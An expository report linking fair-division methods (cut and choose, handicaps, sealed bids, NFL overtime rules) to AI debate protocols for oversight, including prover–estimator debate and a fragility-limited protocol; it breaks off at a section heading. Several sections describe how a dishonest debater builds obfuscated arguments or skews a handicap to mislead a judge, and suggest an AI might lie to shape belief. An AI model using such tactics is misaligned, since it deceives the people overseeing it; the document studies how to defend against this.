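Two sides can also divide the chance of winning a contest instead of a sum of money. Professional American football used to settle ties by sudden death, in which the first team to score won and a coin toss decided who could start with the ball. In 2002, the team that won the toss won 17 of the 25 games that went to overtime. *How to Divide the Possession of a Football?* (Che and Hendershott, 2007) examines an alternative in which one team names the yard line where play will start and the other decides who gets the ball there. PFF, a football statistics site, discussed a similar proposal by the Baltimore Ravens and pointed out that the coach who names the spot has to find the yard line where the opponent has the same chance of winning whether it attacks or defends.

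Suppose a contest has two sides and no draws, and let w(h) be the favoured side's chance of winning with a handicap of size h. Assume the players are equally able, so that w depends only on the side and the handicap.

**Claim.** Suppose w falls continuously from above one half to below it as h rises, and both players know w. Then the setter and the chooser can each guarantee themselves a chance of one half.

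**Proof.** Since w is continuous, it equals one half at some handicap h*. A setter who names h* has a chance of one half whichever side the chooser takes. At any other handicap the two sides' chances still add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or more, and the chooser can take that side. ∎

Che and Hendershott prove a version for teams of unequal ability. The setter names the yard line at which each team is equally likely to win with or without the ball. This removes the advantage of possession but not of ability, so the stronger team still wins more than half the time. Two copies of the same AI model debating each other should be nearly equal in ability, but a strong model and a weak one would not be.

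Continuity also matters. In Nim between perfect players, the chance of winning is always 0 or 1, so no h* exists. Whole-number handicaps cause a milder problem. If the favourite wins 55% of the time with one handicap and 45% with the next, the setter can guarantee only a 45% chance of winning. A lottery solves both problems if the draw comes after the choice. For example, Cookie Monster's mother could offer a coin toss between a position that the first player wins and one that the second player wins. If he had to choose who goes first before the coin landed, she would win half the time.

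### A debate with a handicap

The analysis of debate from here on is worked out here and does not come from the fair division literature.

Suppose that Alice and Bob are equally able and both know the right answer to a yes-or-no question, while the judge does not. The side defending the right answer wins 80% of even debates, and every extra rebuttal for the other side lowers that by 10 percentage points. Alice decides how many extra rebuttals to give and to which side. Bob then picks the answer he wants to defend. If the right answer is yes, Alice faces these options:

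| Extra rebuttals for "no" | "Yes" wins | Bob defends | Alice wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | Yes | 20% |
| 1 | 70% | Yes | 30% |
| 2 | 60% | Yes | 40% |
| **3** | **50%** | **Either** | **50%** |
| 4 | 40% | No | 40% |
| 5 | 30% | No | 30% |

The debater who sets the terms can make the debate even by offering three extra rebuttals to whichever side is wrong, "no" if the right answer is yes and "yes" if it is no. These terms are fair to both debaters, but the outcome of an even debate doesn't help the judge tell which answer is right.

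**Claim.** Suppose that after the debaters settle the handicap and the sides, each debater can still guarantee at least a one-half chance of winning, whichever answer is true. Then, if both play well, the judge learns nothing from the verdict about which answer is true.

**Proof.** Let q be the probability that the judge gives to "yes" just before the verdict. If "yes" is true, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1 and neither is below one half, so both are exactly one half. The same is true if "no" is right. By Bayes' rule, the probability of "yes" after a win for the "yes" side is

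½q / (½q + ½(1 − q)) = q,

and the same calculation gives q after a win for the "no" side. ∎

Completeness and soundness are therefore both exactly one half. Because there is no gap between them, repeating the debate doesn't help. Without the handicap, a judge who ran eleven debates and went with the majority would be right about 99% of the time, but with it they would be right only half the time, however many debates they ran.

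The claim applies only to guarantees that hold after the debaters have taken sides. If a coin toss decides who defends which answer and there is no handicap, each debater has an even chance of winning before the toss, and the right answer still wins 80% of the time. Che and Hendershott object to the coin toss in football because it leaves one team worse off after the toss. A debate judge needs that disadvantage, because the debater who draws the wrong answer should find it harder to win. A designer who wants to be fair to the debaters can therefore assign sides by coin toss and add no handicap.

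### Reading the answer in the handicap

With a handicap, the judge learns from Alice's offer instead of the verdict. When she gives the "no" side three extra rebuttals, she reveals that "yes" is the favourite. The judge learns more from an honest offer than from a single verdict, because the offer always identifies the favourite and its size shows how strong a favourite it is, while the verdict of an even debate is right 80% of the time.

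The favourite is the answer easier to defend in front of this judge, which may not be the true one. Suppose the judge has a blind spot on some topic, so that the wrong answer wins 60% of debates held on equal terms. Alice will then give one extra rebuttal to the side with the right answer, and a judge who infers from her offer that the other side is right will be wrong every time. A judge who went with the verdict of one debate on equal terms would be right 40% of the time.

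If both debaters know the right answer and care only about winning, Alice has a good reason to make an honest offer, since Bob will take the better side and she will lose 10 points for each rebuttal too many or too few. The judge can't skip the debate just because the verdict is uninformative, since without a debate Bob could not punish a false offer. Running a random tenth of the debates would be enough, as long as Alice couldn't tell in advance which ones.

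The protocol is less secure if Bob doesn't know the answer. Suppose he thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely and flips a coin to choose his side, whatever handicap Alice offers. She is then equally likely to end up on either side, so her chance of winning is exactly one half. She does as well by offering no handicap or marking the wrong answer as the favourite as she does by being honest.

The honest price in Landeo and Spier's model has the same weakness. If the uninformed partner flips a coin, the informed partner gets half the true total on average, whatever price they name. Landeo and Spier mention another equilibrium in a footnote, in which the informed partner always names half the average total. Both equilibria split the money fairly on average, but an outsider can learn what the firm is worth only from the honest price. A rule that makes the better-informed partner propose may therefore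 satisfy a court without helping a judge who wants to know the truth.

Bob needs to know very little to remove this weakness. Suppose the right answer is "yes" and there is a 20% chance that Bob knows it. Alice can't tell whether he does, and he flips a coin if he doesn't. If she offers no handicap, she has a 20% chance of winning against an informed Bob and a 50% chance against an uninformed one, or 44% overall. If she gives the "yes" side three extra rebuttals, that side is certain to win. An informed Bob will pick it, so her overall chance falls to 40%. The honest offer still gives her 50%, so honesty is now strictly better.

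If Bob knows the answer and Alice doesn't, her offer contains no information, but his choice of side does. He will pick the right answer and win 80% of the time. Similarly, an informed partner who buys at the average price reveals that the firm is worth more than average.

So far, Alice has cared only about winning. Now suppose that the right answer is "no", that she wants the judge to believe "yes", and that the judge believes whichever answer her offer marks as the favourite. An honest offer would give her a 50% chance of winning. To mark "yes" as the favourite, she has to give at least one extra rebuttal to the "no" side, which was already stronger. Bob will then defend "no" and win 90% of the time, so lying lowers Alice's chance of winning from 50% to 10%. She will lie if she values the judge's belief at more than 0.4 of a win. An AI system that wanted people to act on its answer might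 value their belief more than that.

A judge who suspects this can use the verdict as evidence again, because a dishonest handicap can leave the debate uneven. Suppose Alice always gives three extra rebuttals to the "no" side, whichever answer is right. The debate is then even if "yes" is right, but the "no" side is certain to win if "no" is right. A judge who began with even odds and saw only the offer and the verdict could be sure of "yes" after a win for "yes", and would put its probability at one third after a win for "no".

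### Sealed reports

A referee can ask both players to report at the same time instead of letting one respond to the other. The two-player surplus procedure in *Better Ways to Cut a Cake* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2007) works this way. Each player secretly reports a valuation of the whole cake, and the referee finds each player's midpoint, which splits the cake into two parts that player values equally. Each player gets the part on the outer side of their own midpoint. The referee then cuts the surplus between the midpoints, normally so that both players receive the same proportion of what it is worth to them. If that proportion would be below one half, a further rule gives a larger proportion to the player who values the surplus more.

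Dora and Felix's midpoints on the chocolate and vanilla cake are 0.3125 and 0.643. The referee cuts at 0.469, which gives each player 70% of the value they place on the surplus. Dora ends up with 0.75 and Felix with 0.719. Cut and choose gave all or nearly all of the surplus to one of them.

Brams and colleagues call the procedure strategy-proof, but they mean only that a player who doesn't know the other's valuation can't be sure of gaining by lying. Responding to an earlier version of their paper, Hill (2008) showed in *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting* that every fair procedure meets this standard. If both players have the same valuation and tell the same lie, one of them gets no more than half the cake, which a fair procedure already guarantees to an honest player. The label therefore adds nothing to the guarantee of a fair share. If Dora knew Felix's midpoint, she could falsely report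 her own as 0.64 and get at least 0.856.

Sealed reports can also be single numbers. In Van Essen and Wooders' version of the buy–sell clause, both partners write down a price before a random draw decides whose price applies. The partner whose price was not drawn buys if their price was higher and sells if it was lower. A partner can still safely name half of what the firm is worth to them, and in equilibrium the firm goes to the partner who values it more.

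Che and Hendershott (2006), in *Auctioning the NFL Overtime Possession*, propose that teams submit sealed bids for the ball in overtime. If the coaches write down 18 and 21 yards, the team that bid 18 gets the ball and starts 18 yards from its own end zone. In their 2007 paper, they assume each team has some private information about how overtime is likely to go, and find that in any equilibrium a team's bid rises strictly with that information. An observer who knew both bidding strategies could therefore work out from the two bids what each team knew. When one team names the spot and the other chooses, the observer sees only one number and one choice. They also find that the chooser has the advantage on average under this rule, and that sealed bids are fairer.

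In a debate, Alice and Bob could each write down the handicap they think would make the contest even. A random draw would decide whose number applied. The other debater would defend "yes" if their own number put a heavier handicap on "yes" than the applied number did, and "no" if it put a lighter one. If both know that "yes" is right and want only to win, both will write down three extra rebuttals for "no", and the judge will have two matching numbers instead of one.

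If "no" is right and Alice wants the judge to believe "yes", sealing the numbers reduces her penalty for lying. Half the time Bob's honest number applies and she has an even chance, so marking "yes" as the favourite by one rebuttal loses her only 20 points on average instead of 40. But Bob's number now conflicts with hers, so the judge can see that one of the numbers is wrong. This protection depends on Bob knowing the answer and the debaters not coordinating their reports.

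The number of rebuttals matters to the judge only because it stands for a probability. Three extra rebuttals for "no" mean that "yes" would win 80% of even debates. A designer could leave out the rebuttals and ask a debater to commit to the probability itself.

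## Debates in which one side commits to probabilities

Prover–estimator debate, a 2025 design by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, makes one debater commit to probabilities. Alice, the prover, answers a question and splits her argument into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each sub-claim is true. Alice then picks one of his numbers and bets that it is too high or too low. In ordinary debate, a dishonest debater can make an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. The design is meant to fix this weakness.

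### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges, on topics such as an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers accepted only judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the judges were attentive but couldn't settle the debates from their own knowledge.

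Whenever dishonest debaters found a loophole, the researchers changed the rules. To stop debaters from dodging questions, they required them to state explicit claims and then argue about one disputed claim at a time. To stop a debater from changing what they had meant by a word, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. But they found no rule that dealt with obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain very few false steps, in places neither debater knows. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being false. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, and the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

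Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number so large that no known method can factor it in practice. A quick test shows that it has prime factors smaller than itself, without revealing them. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, because there are none below some number X and none above X. Both debaters know that at least one of these two claims is false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one to attack could also factor the number.

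A debater can build an obfuscated argument for a false claim F without relying on special facts about numbers. The debater picks a related claim A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it is "if A, then F", and otherwise it is "A". The debater can then defend each assertion in the same way, using a new claim that also has about a 50% chance of being true. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 steps, of which exactly one is false, so a judge who checks a step at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

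Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they had studied. They gave examples rather than success rates, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. But the honest arguments they wrote out for comparison show how hard the judge's task was. Less than half of each argument took about 30 claims. When the debaters reached claims simple enough to judge, their probabilities differed by about four percentage points at most, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

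The 2018 theorem about debate avoids this problem because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with ordinary debaters, people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough that a few flaws would not make it wrong. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras relies on thorough checking and requires the debaters to write out the whole argument. For a large piece of software, that would mean documenting how and why every part works. Prover–estimator debate relies on robustness instead.

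### The rules of the bet

Barnes and Christiano had already tried asking debaters for probabilities, and they noticed that just picking a winner encourages exaggeration. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. The dishonest number looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true. Barnes and Christiano therefore scored debaters by how strongly the outcome favoured one debater's probabilities over the other's. With natural logarithms, the exaggerator gains 0.02 points 98% of the time but loses 5.3 points the other 2%.

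Prover–estimator debate prevents exaggeration by letting Alice bet in either direction against the probability Bob gives a claim. If Bob says p, he in effect offers to buy or sell, at price p, a ticket that pays one point if the claim is true. Alice can say that p is too low, which amounts to buying the ticket, or too high, which amounts to selling it to him. If she believes the claim has probability t, she expects to gain t − p by buying and p − t by selling. Bob loses whatever she gains, so his best price is t, at which she expects no profit from either.

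In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, the debate works as follows:

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. A trusted random draw comes up "yes" with that probability. Alice scores one point if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate, p, is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims. An agreed rule turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim, for example "true if most of the sub-claims are true".
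4. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
5. A random draw selects one combination using Bob's probabilities, and the rule turns it into a value v, which is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Alice scores the round's stake times v − p if she said "too low", the stake times p − v if she said "too high", and nothing if she said "about right".
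6. Alice picks one sub-claim to continue with, and Bob's probability for it becomes the new p. The debaters repeat steps 2 to 6 until they have made d splits.
7. Alice bets on p once more. The judge says whether the remaining claim is true, and Alice scores as in step 5, with the judge's answer in place of v.

Bob's score is always minus Alice's.

Step 5 checks whether Bob is consistent. On average, v equals the probability that his new estimates imply for the old claim. Alice profits if that probability has moved away from p in the direction she predicted. In the shorter account of the original version in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the judge makes this comparison directly.

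Bob has to give probabilities to combinations of answers because the answers may depend on each other. He might know, for example, that exactly one of ten steps is false without knowing which. At the end of the debate, a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the exchange supplies the evidence for the last claim, so she can't tailor the evidence to the debate.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ, which the designer chooses. If the opening is worth 1 point, the first consistency check is worth ρ points, the next ρ², and so on up to ρ^(d+1) for the judge's question. Two accounts use different units for the stakes but keep the ratio between rounds fixed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues number the rounds backwards from d to 0 and set the stake in round k at r^k, with r = 1/ρ, so the final stake is 1. Brown-Cohen and Irving number the rounds forwards and use an r greater than 2, so r^k grows from round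 to round.

### Two rounds with numbers

Suppose the question is whether at least two of three trials support a drug. All three do, but the judge doesn't know this. Alice answers yes and splits her claim once, into a sub-claim for each trial. The debate therefore has one round with a consistency check and one with a question to the judge. With ρ = 2, the stakes are 1, 2 and 4 points.

An honest Bob gives the claim and each trial a probability of 1. A dishonest Bob might start by giving the claim only 0.2. He must then either tell the truth about the trials or keep up the lie. To keep it up, he can say there is a 20% chance that all three trials support the drug and an 80% chance that only one does, with each trial equally likely to be the one. The claim would still have a probability of 0.2, but each trial would have a probability of about 0.467.

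The table shows Alice's average scores if she always says that Bob's numbers are too low.

| Bob's strategy | Opening | Consistency check | Judge's question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest throughout | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Lies, then tells the truth about the trials | 0.2 | 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6 | 0 | **1.8** |
| Lies throughout | 0.2 | 0 | 4 × (1 − 0.467) = 2.13 | **2.33** |

Bob saves 0.8 points at the opening by lying, but he later loses 1.6 points in the consistency check if he changes his story, or 2.13 points from the judge's answer if he sticks to it.

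### Stability

Bob's lie failed because he couldn't make the claim look doubtful without being badly wrong about at least one trial. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within e of the truth, the probability his estimates imply for the conclusion is within ρe of the truth. The argument from the three trials is 1.5-stable, since Bob needed errors of 0.533 about the trials to support an error of 0.8 about the claim.

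Their example is a large literature on a drug, in which two thirds of the studies find that it works. Overturning the majority would require a sixth of all the studies to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Bob can therefore reject the conclusion only by giving the favourable studies, on average, at least a 25% chance of being wrong, which makes the argument 4-stable.

**Claim.** Alice can average at least 1 point, whatever Bob does, if her answer is right, she knows the correct answer to every sub-claim, and her argument is ρ-stable at every split.

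**Proof.** Alice always picks the sub-claim where Bob's estimate is furthest from the truth, and bets in the direction of the truth. If e₀ is the error in Bob's opening estimate, she scores 1 − e₀ on average at the opening.

In a consistency check with stake s, let e be the error in Bob's old estimate and e′ the error in the new estimate that Alice picks. By stability, Bob's new estimates put the old claim within ρe′ of the truth. So he has moved at least e − ρe′ towards the truth, and Alice scores at least se − sρe′.

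The next stake is sρ, so the next round brings in sρe′ before any deduction of its own. That cancels the deduction in this round. The last round has no deduction, because the judge's answer is taken to be the truth. Only the first term, ρe₀, is left. Alice's total is therefore at least 1 − e₀ + ρe₀, which is never below 1 because ρ is at least 1. ∎

The proof follows the argument of Brown-Cohen and colleagues in different units. The stakes have to rise because Bob can spread one large error at the top over many small errors further down, and higher stakes make up for the smaller size of each error.

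A correct argument can still fail if it isn't stable enough. Suppose Alice has a valid proof with ten steps, all of which must be true, and ρ is still 2. Bob says the conclusion has no chance of being true because exactly one step is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each step then gets a probability of 0.9. Alice scores nothing at the opening or in the consistency check, and gets 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 points when the judge confirms the step she picks. Bob does better by lying than by telling the truth, which would have lost him a full point.

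The designer could protect Alice by setting ρ at 10, because a claim that depends on all ten sub-claims is 10-stable. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows in proportion to ρ^d. If ρ is as large as the number of sub-claims, training needs about as many debates as it would if Bob picked sub-claims at random in an ordinary debate. Training needs far fewer when an argument has many sub-claims but a small ρ. With 30 sub-claims at each of five levels, the full argument has 24.3 million end points, but if ρ is 4, ρ^d is 1,024.

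This makes the protocol better suited to conclusions that rest on a body of evidence, as in much of science and law, than to chains of deduction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover–estimator debate for the rest.

### Whether independent evidence helps

The original version offered a way to make arguments stable. Brown-Cohen and Irving explain that if enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim, Alice can base the claim on a majority vote among them, an error-correction method due to John von Neumann. If each of five pieces has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. They add that someone would need a reason to believe the evidence is independent, and they ask whether a human judge could tell.

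However, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed an error in the original main theorem, and joined the July 2026 version as co-authors. The mistaken definition of stability limited Bob's error about each sub-claim given the answers to earlier ones, whereas the corrected definition limits only his error about each sub-claim by itself.

A calculation for this report suggests that majority voting doesn't help under the corrected definition. Bob can keep each error small but make the errors coincide. With five pieces of sound evidence, he can say there is a 16.7% chance that three of them, picked at random, are wrong together. By his account, each piece then has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the majority has a 16.7% chance. This casts more doubt on the claim than a 10% error about a single piece of evidence could. The main text of the 2026 version no longer uses the construction,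 and it lists as an open question which problems have stable arguments.

### Why a lying prover earns about nothing

In a variant of the ten-step proof, one step is false and neither debater can tell which. Alice still says that the conclusion is true. Bob again gives the conclusion a probability of 0 and each step a probability of 0.9, but now he is reporting his honest estimates.

Alice scores no points at the opening, and Bob's estimates are consistent. Whichever step she picks, it has a 90% chance of being true. If she says that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.4 points when the judge confirms the step and loses 3.6 when the judge rejects it, for an average of zero. If she says that 0.9 is too high, the gains and losses are reversed, and the average is still zero. She would have scored a point at the opening if she had admitted that the conclusion was false.

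In the original form of debate, Bob would have to name the false step, and he would be right only one time in ten. With five levels of such splits, he would find the flaw once in 100,000 debates. Here he only has to express the right amount of doubt. To profit from a false argument, Alice has to find an error in Bob's numbers, and she can't because she doesn't know where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and Irving compare her to a programmer who has put all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but the programmer may not know where they are any more than the reviewer does.

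Under the general result, for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small margin. Bob can therefore hold an Alice who is right 70% of the time to an average of little more than 0.7 points, while an honest Alice with stable arguments can average about 1.

To prove this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start with a Bob who assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. They look for a test, built from Alice's ways of picking sub-claims and directions, that distinguishes his estimates from the truth on average. If they find one, they adjust the estimates in the direction that removes the difference, then look again. This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, and a standard result limits the number of adjustments based on the number of sub-claims and the margin allowed, but not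 on how hard the sub-claims are. When no such test is left, Alice has no profitable way to bet.

Nobody could carry out this procedure, because every adjustment compares Bob's estimates with the truth. It proves only that a suitable Bob exists and needs limited computation. Training would have to find him by other means. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the agents they trained settled into degenerate strategies instead.

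The amount of computation is limited in theory, but the limit can be very large. Suppose that ρ is 4, the debate has five levels, and the designer wants a guarantee that Alice answers at least 90% of questions correctly in equilibrium. The margin then contributes a factor of about 42 billion to the formula for the size of Bob's strategy. Another factor grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim and reaches about a billion for ten sub-claims. These are upper limits, and a trained model might need far less. The guarantee also requires Alice to have a stable argument on all but about one question in 205,000, because the final bet is worth 4,096 times the opening bet and a single bad loss can cancel her earnings from thousands of honest answers. The same condition applies to her knowledge of the sub-claims.

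### The estimate as a cut

The comparison with cake cutting is this report's own and doesn't come from Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Bob's estimate is like a cut, because it divides the bet on a sub-claim into two sides. Alice's "too low" or "too high" is like the chooser's pick of a piece. Bob doesn't know which side she will take, so he does best to make them equally attractive. A buy–sell clause is a closer match, since Bob names a price at which Alice may buy or sell.

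Unlike a debate with a fair handicap, this contest can inform the judge about the right answer, because the opening draw isn't an even bet. Alice gains from the draw only to the extent that Bob's estimate agrees with her answer, so she has a reason to agree with it. The later bets average zero when Bob plays well, and they give him a reason to make the estimate honest. A designer can therefore use Alice's average score to see whether training has worked.

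The two cases differ in what each player has to know. Dora can find her safe cut from her own valuation alone, and it protects her half even if Felix knows everything about her. But Bob's safe number depends on what Alice can work out. If neither of them can tell which of ten steps is false, 0.9 is safe. If Alice can tell, she picks the false step, says that 0.9 is too high and scores 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 points. That is more than three times the honest total, and she gets it by defending a wrong answer and pointing out her own mistake.

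A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked about this case, in which Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes two debaters with the same heuristics, such as two copies of one model. He thought Alice shouldn't be able to hide a flaw if Bob could also see her reasoning or context. He wrote that the result no longer holds if Alice is a stronger or very different model. Cut and choose does not require the two parties to be similar.

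Bob's protection, unlike Dora's, also holds only on average over many questions. Suppose the debaters face 100 sub-claims, 90 of which are true, and can't tell which. If Bob assigns each a probability of 0.9, Alice can't profit overall, but Bob is still off by 0.9 on the ten false ones. The judge therefore can't treat the score of a single debate as a verdict.

Finally, Bob's strategy has to fit Alice's. Within a round, Bob announces his numbers before Alice bets, as a cutter moves before a chooser. But the guarantee is for a Stackelberg game led by Alice, in which Bob chooses his strategy in response to hers, so his estimates may fail against an Alice who plays differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy. The 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues gives a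 guarantee that holds for each question and doesn't depend on Alice's strategy.

### What Barnes thinks remains unsolved

Beth Barnes, who led the human experiments with Christiano, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work had impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change in the next version. The title is the same in the July 2026 version.

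She objects that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 report, where the challenge was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then reject many correct ones too. In the RSA-2048 example, a debater who falsely claims that the number has no smaller factors should earn almost no reward under the protocol. But a debater who proves that it does have them may need a chain of lemmas that must all be true. Such an argument is unstable, so the protocol doesn't ensure that the honest proof is rewarded as it should be.

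Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes to explain. He suggested that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had feared dishonest debaters would win, so the result should be significant news to them. He also asked whether her real concern was that the proof shows only that a small Bob exists, which might be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen the problem as one of completeness, meaning that honest debaters with good arguments might be unable to win.

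Irving agreed with Barnes's original comment. He added that later debate experiments had been too weak to detect the problem, so researchers had done too little work on its details. He and his colleagues wanted to run more debates with human participants and build datasets that test for obfuscated arguments. Barnes favoured well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and thought experimenters should ask whether debate reaches the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

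The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured, rather than about the mathematics. Pfau proposed starting by giving the debaters a textbook proof that the judge can't see and asking whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural. Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence would look like in such a case.

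Barnes saw two grounds for hope. Obfuscated arguments may turn out to be rare, either because they are hard to construct for arbitrary claims or because debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Alternatively, someone might design a protocol that accepts a fragile argument when the debaters understand it well enough that they would quickly find any flaw. Li and colleagues have since proved that a protocol needs many questions to check a fragile argument if it can learn about human judgement only by asking them. They leave open whether a protocol could avoid this limit by using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

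## Debates that limit how fragile an argument may be

In prover–estimator debate, Bob's probabilities protect him only on average, and only if training has fitted them to Alice's way of arguing. In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol in which Bob gives no probabilities. Alice commits to a yes or no for every sub-claim, and she loses if her conclusion depends on too few of those answers. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random and makes her defend it. If her conclusion is false, he has a known chance of exposing her, whatever strategy she uses.

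### The rules of the debate

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining answers, such as "the claim is true if most of its sub-claims are true". The designer sets the number of levels, d, and a limit on fragility, ρ. In the layout of the cake-cutting protocols, with advice in brackets, the debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question. (Give the right answer.)
2. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says yes or no to each. (Answer truthfully, and choose a split that isn't fragile.) She loses if the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending.
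3. Bob may show that the split's fragility is above ρ, in which case Alice loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim. (Pick at random, using the weights explained below.) Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and the debaters go back to step 2.
5. After d splits, the human judge answers the sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her and loses if not.

Li and colleagues make Bob's random choice of sub-claims part of the protocol. But an honest Alice with a good argument wins whichever sub-claims he picks, so the weights protect only Bob.

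Their example is an AI system that carries out a social science study and has to justify a statistical assumption. Suppose people would accept the assumption if most of the published papers on the subject were correct and supported it. There are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support the assumption. If the assumption really lacks majority support, at most 49 papers meet that standard, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, his chance of finding a false claim is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. But if Alice makes the claim for only 50 papers, a single false claim may have created the majority, and Bob's chance can fall to 2%.

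Alice has to commit to all 99 answers before Bob picks. If she could wait, she would tell the truth about whichever paper he picked and keep her false answers for the others.

### Measuring fragility

Fractional block sensitivity quantifies the difference between those two arguments. It is defined using sensitive blocks. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse her conclusion. When she says yes to 50 papers, each of the 50 is a sensitive block by itself, but when she says yes to 66, the smallest sensitive blocks contain 17 papers.

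Now give every sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more. For each sub-claim, the weights of the blocks that contain it may add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible under that limit:

> maximise the sum of w(B) over all sensitive blocks B,
> subject to: for every sub-claim i, the sum of w(B) over the blocks containing i is at most 1.

The weights measure how well a debater can hide false answers. If Alice chooses a block with probability proportional to its weight and puts her false answers there, her conclusion is always false, but each answer is false with probability at most 1 divided by the total weight.

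This is a linear program, and every linear program has a counterpart called its dual. Here the dual puts weights on sub-claims instead of blocks:

> minimise the sum of t(i) over all sub-claims i, with every t(i) zero or more,
> subject to: for every sensitive block B, the sum of t(i) over the sub-claims in B is at least 1.

*Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) calls the weights on blocks a fractional packing and the weights on sub-claims a fractional hitting set. By linear programming duality, the largest packing and the smallest hitting set have the same total weight. Bob divides each t(i) by that total to get his probability of picking sub-claim i.

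In many arguments, Alice says yes to m sub-claims, and her conclusion changes exactly when at least k of those answers are false. The fractional block sensitivity is then m/k. Giving each sub-claim a weight of 1/k satisfies the dual, because every sensitive block contains at least k sub-claims, and these weights total m/k. Spreading weight evenly over all groups of k sub-claims, until each sub-claim reaches its limit of 1, also gives a total of m/k. Since the two totals agree, neither can be improved.

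| Alice's argument | m | k | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of n papers agree, and a majority is enough | 2n/3 | about n/6 | 4 |
| 66 of 99 papers agree | 66 | 17 | 3.88 |
| 50 of 99 papers agree | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| All n steps of a proof are true, and the proof needs them all | n | 1 | n |
| Three of three trials succeed, and two are enough | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

Fragility depends on Alice's answers as well as on the rule. If she argues that a ten-step proof fails because step 7 is false, that is the only answer whose reversal would reverse her conclusion, so her argument has a fragility of 1. An argument defending the same proof has a fragility of 10. The protocol is therefore much easier for critics of long proofs than for defenders.

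Bob's weights needn't be equal. Suppose a conclusion requires a sound measuring instrument and at least two successful trials out of three, and Alice says yes to all four sub-claims. The instrument is a sensitive block by itself, and so is any pair of trials. The best weights are 1 for the instrument and 0.5 for each trial. Bob divides each weight by the total, 2.5, so he picks the instrument 40% of the time and each trial 20% of the time. If Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of picking a false answer. If he picked all four with equal probability, he would find a faulty instrument only 25% of the time.

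The linear program has a constraint for every sensitive block, and q sub-claims can have up to 2^q − 1 blocks. That is 1,023 for ten sub-claims and more than a billion for thirty. Bob can avoid this work when the rule treats all sub-claims alike, as a majority vote does, because he only has to count.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an argument is ρ-stable, in the sense that prover–estimator debate requires, exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ. The same arguments therefore qualify for both protocols, but the protocols differ in which debater can exploit a fragile argument. In prover–estimator debate, a dishonest Bob can spread a large doubt thinly over many sub-claims, whereas in the protocol discussed here, a dishonest Alice can hide a few false answers among many true ones.

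### How often Bob catches a false answer

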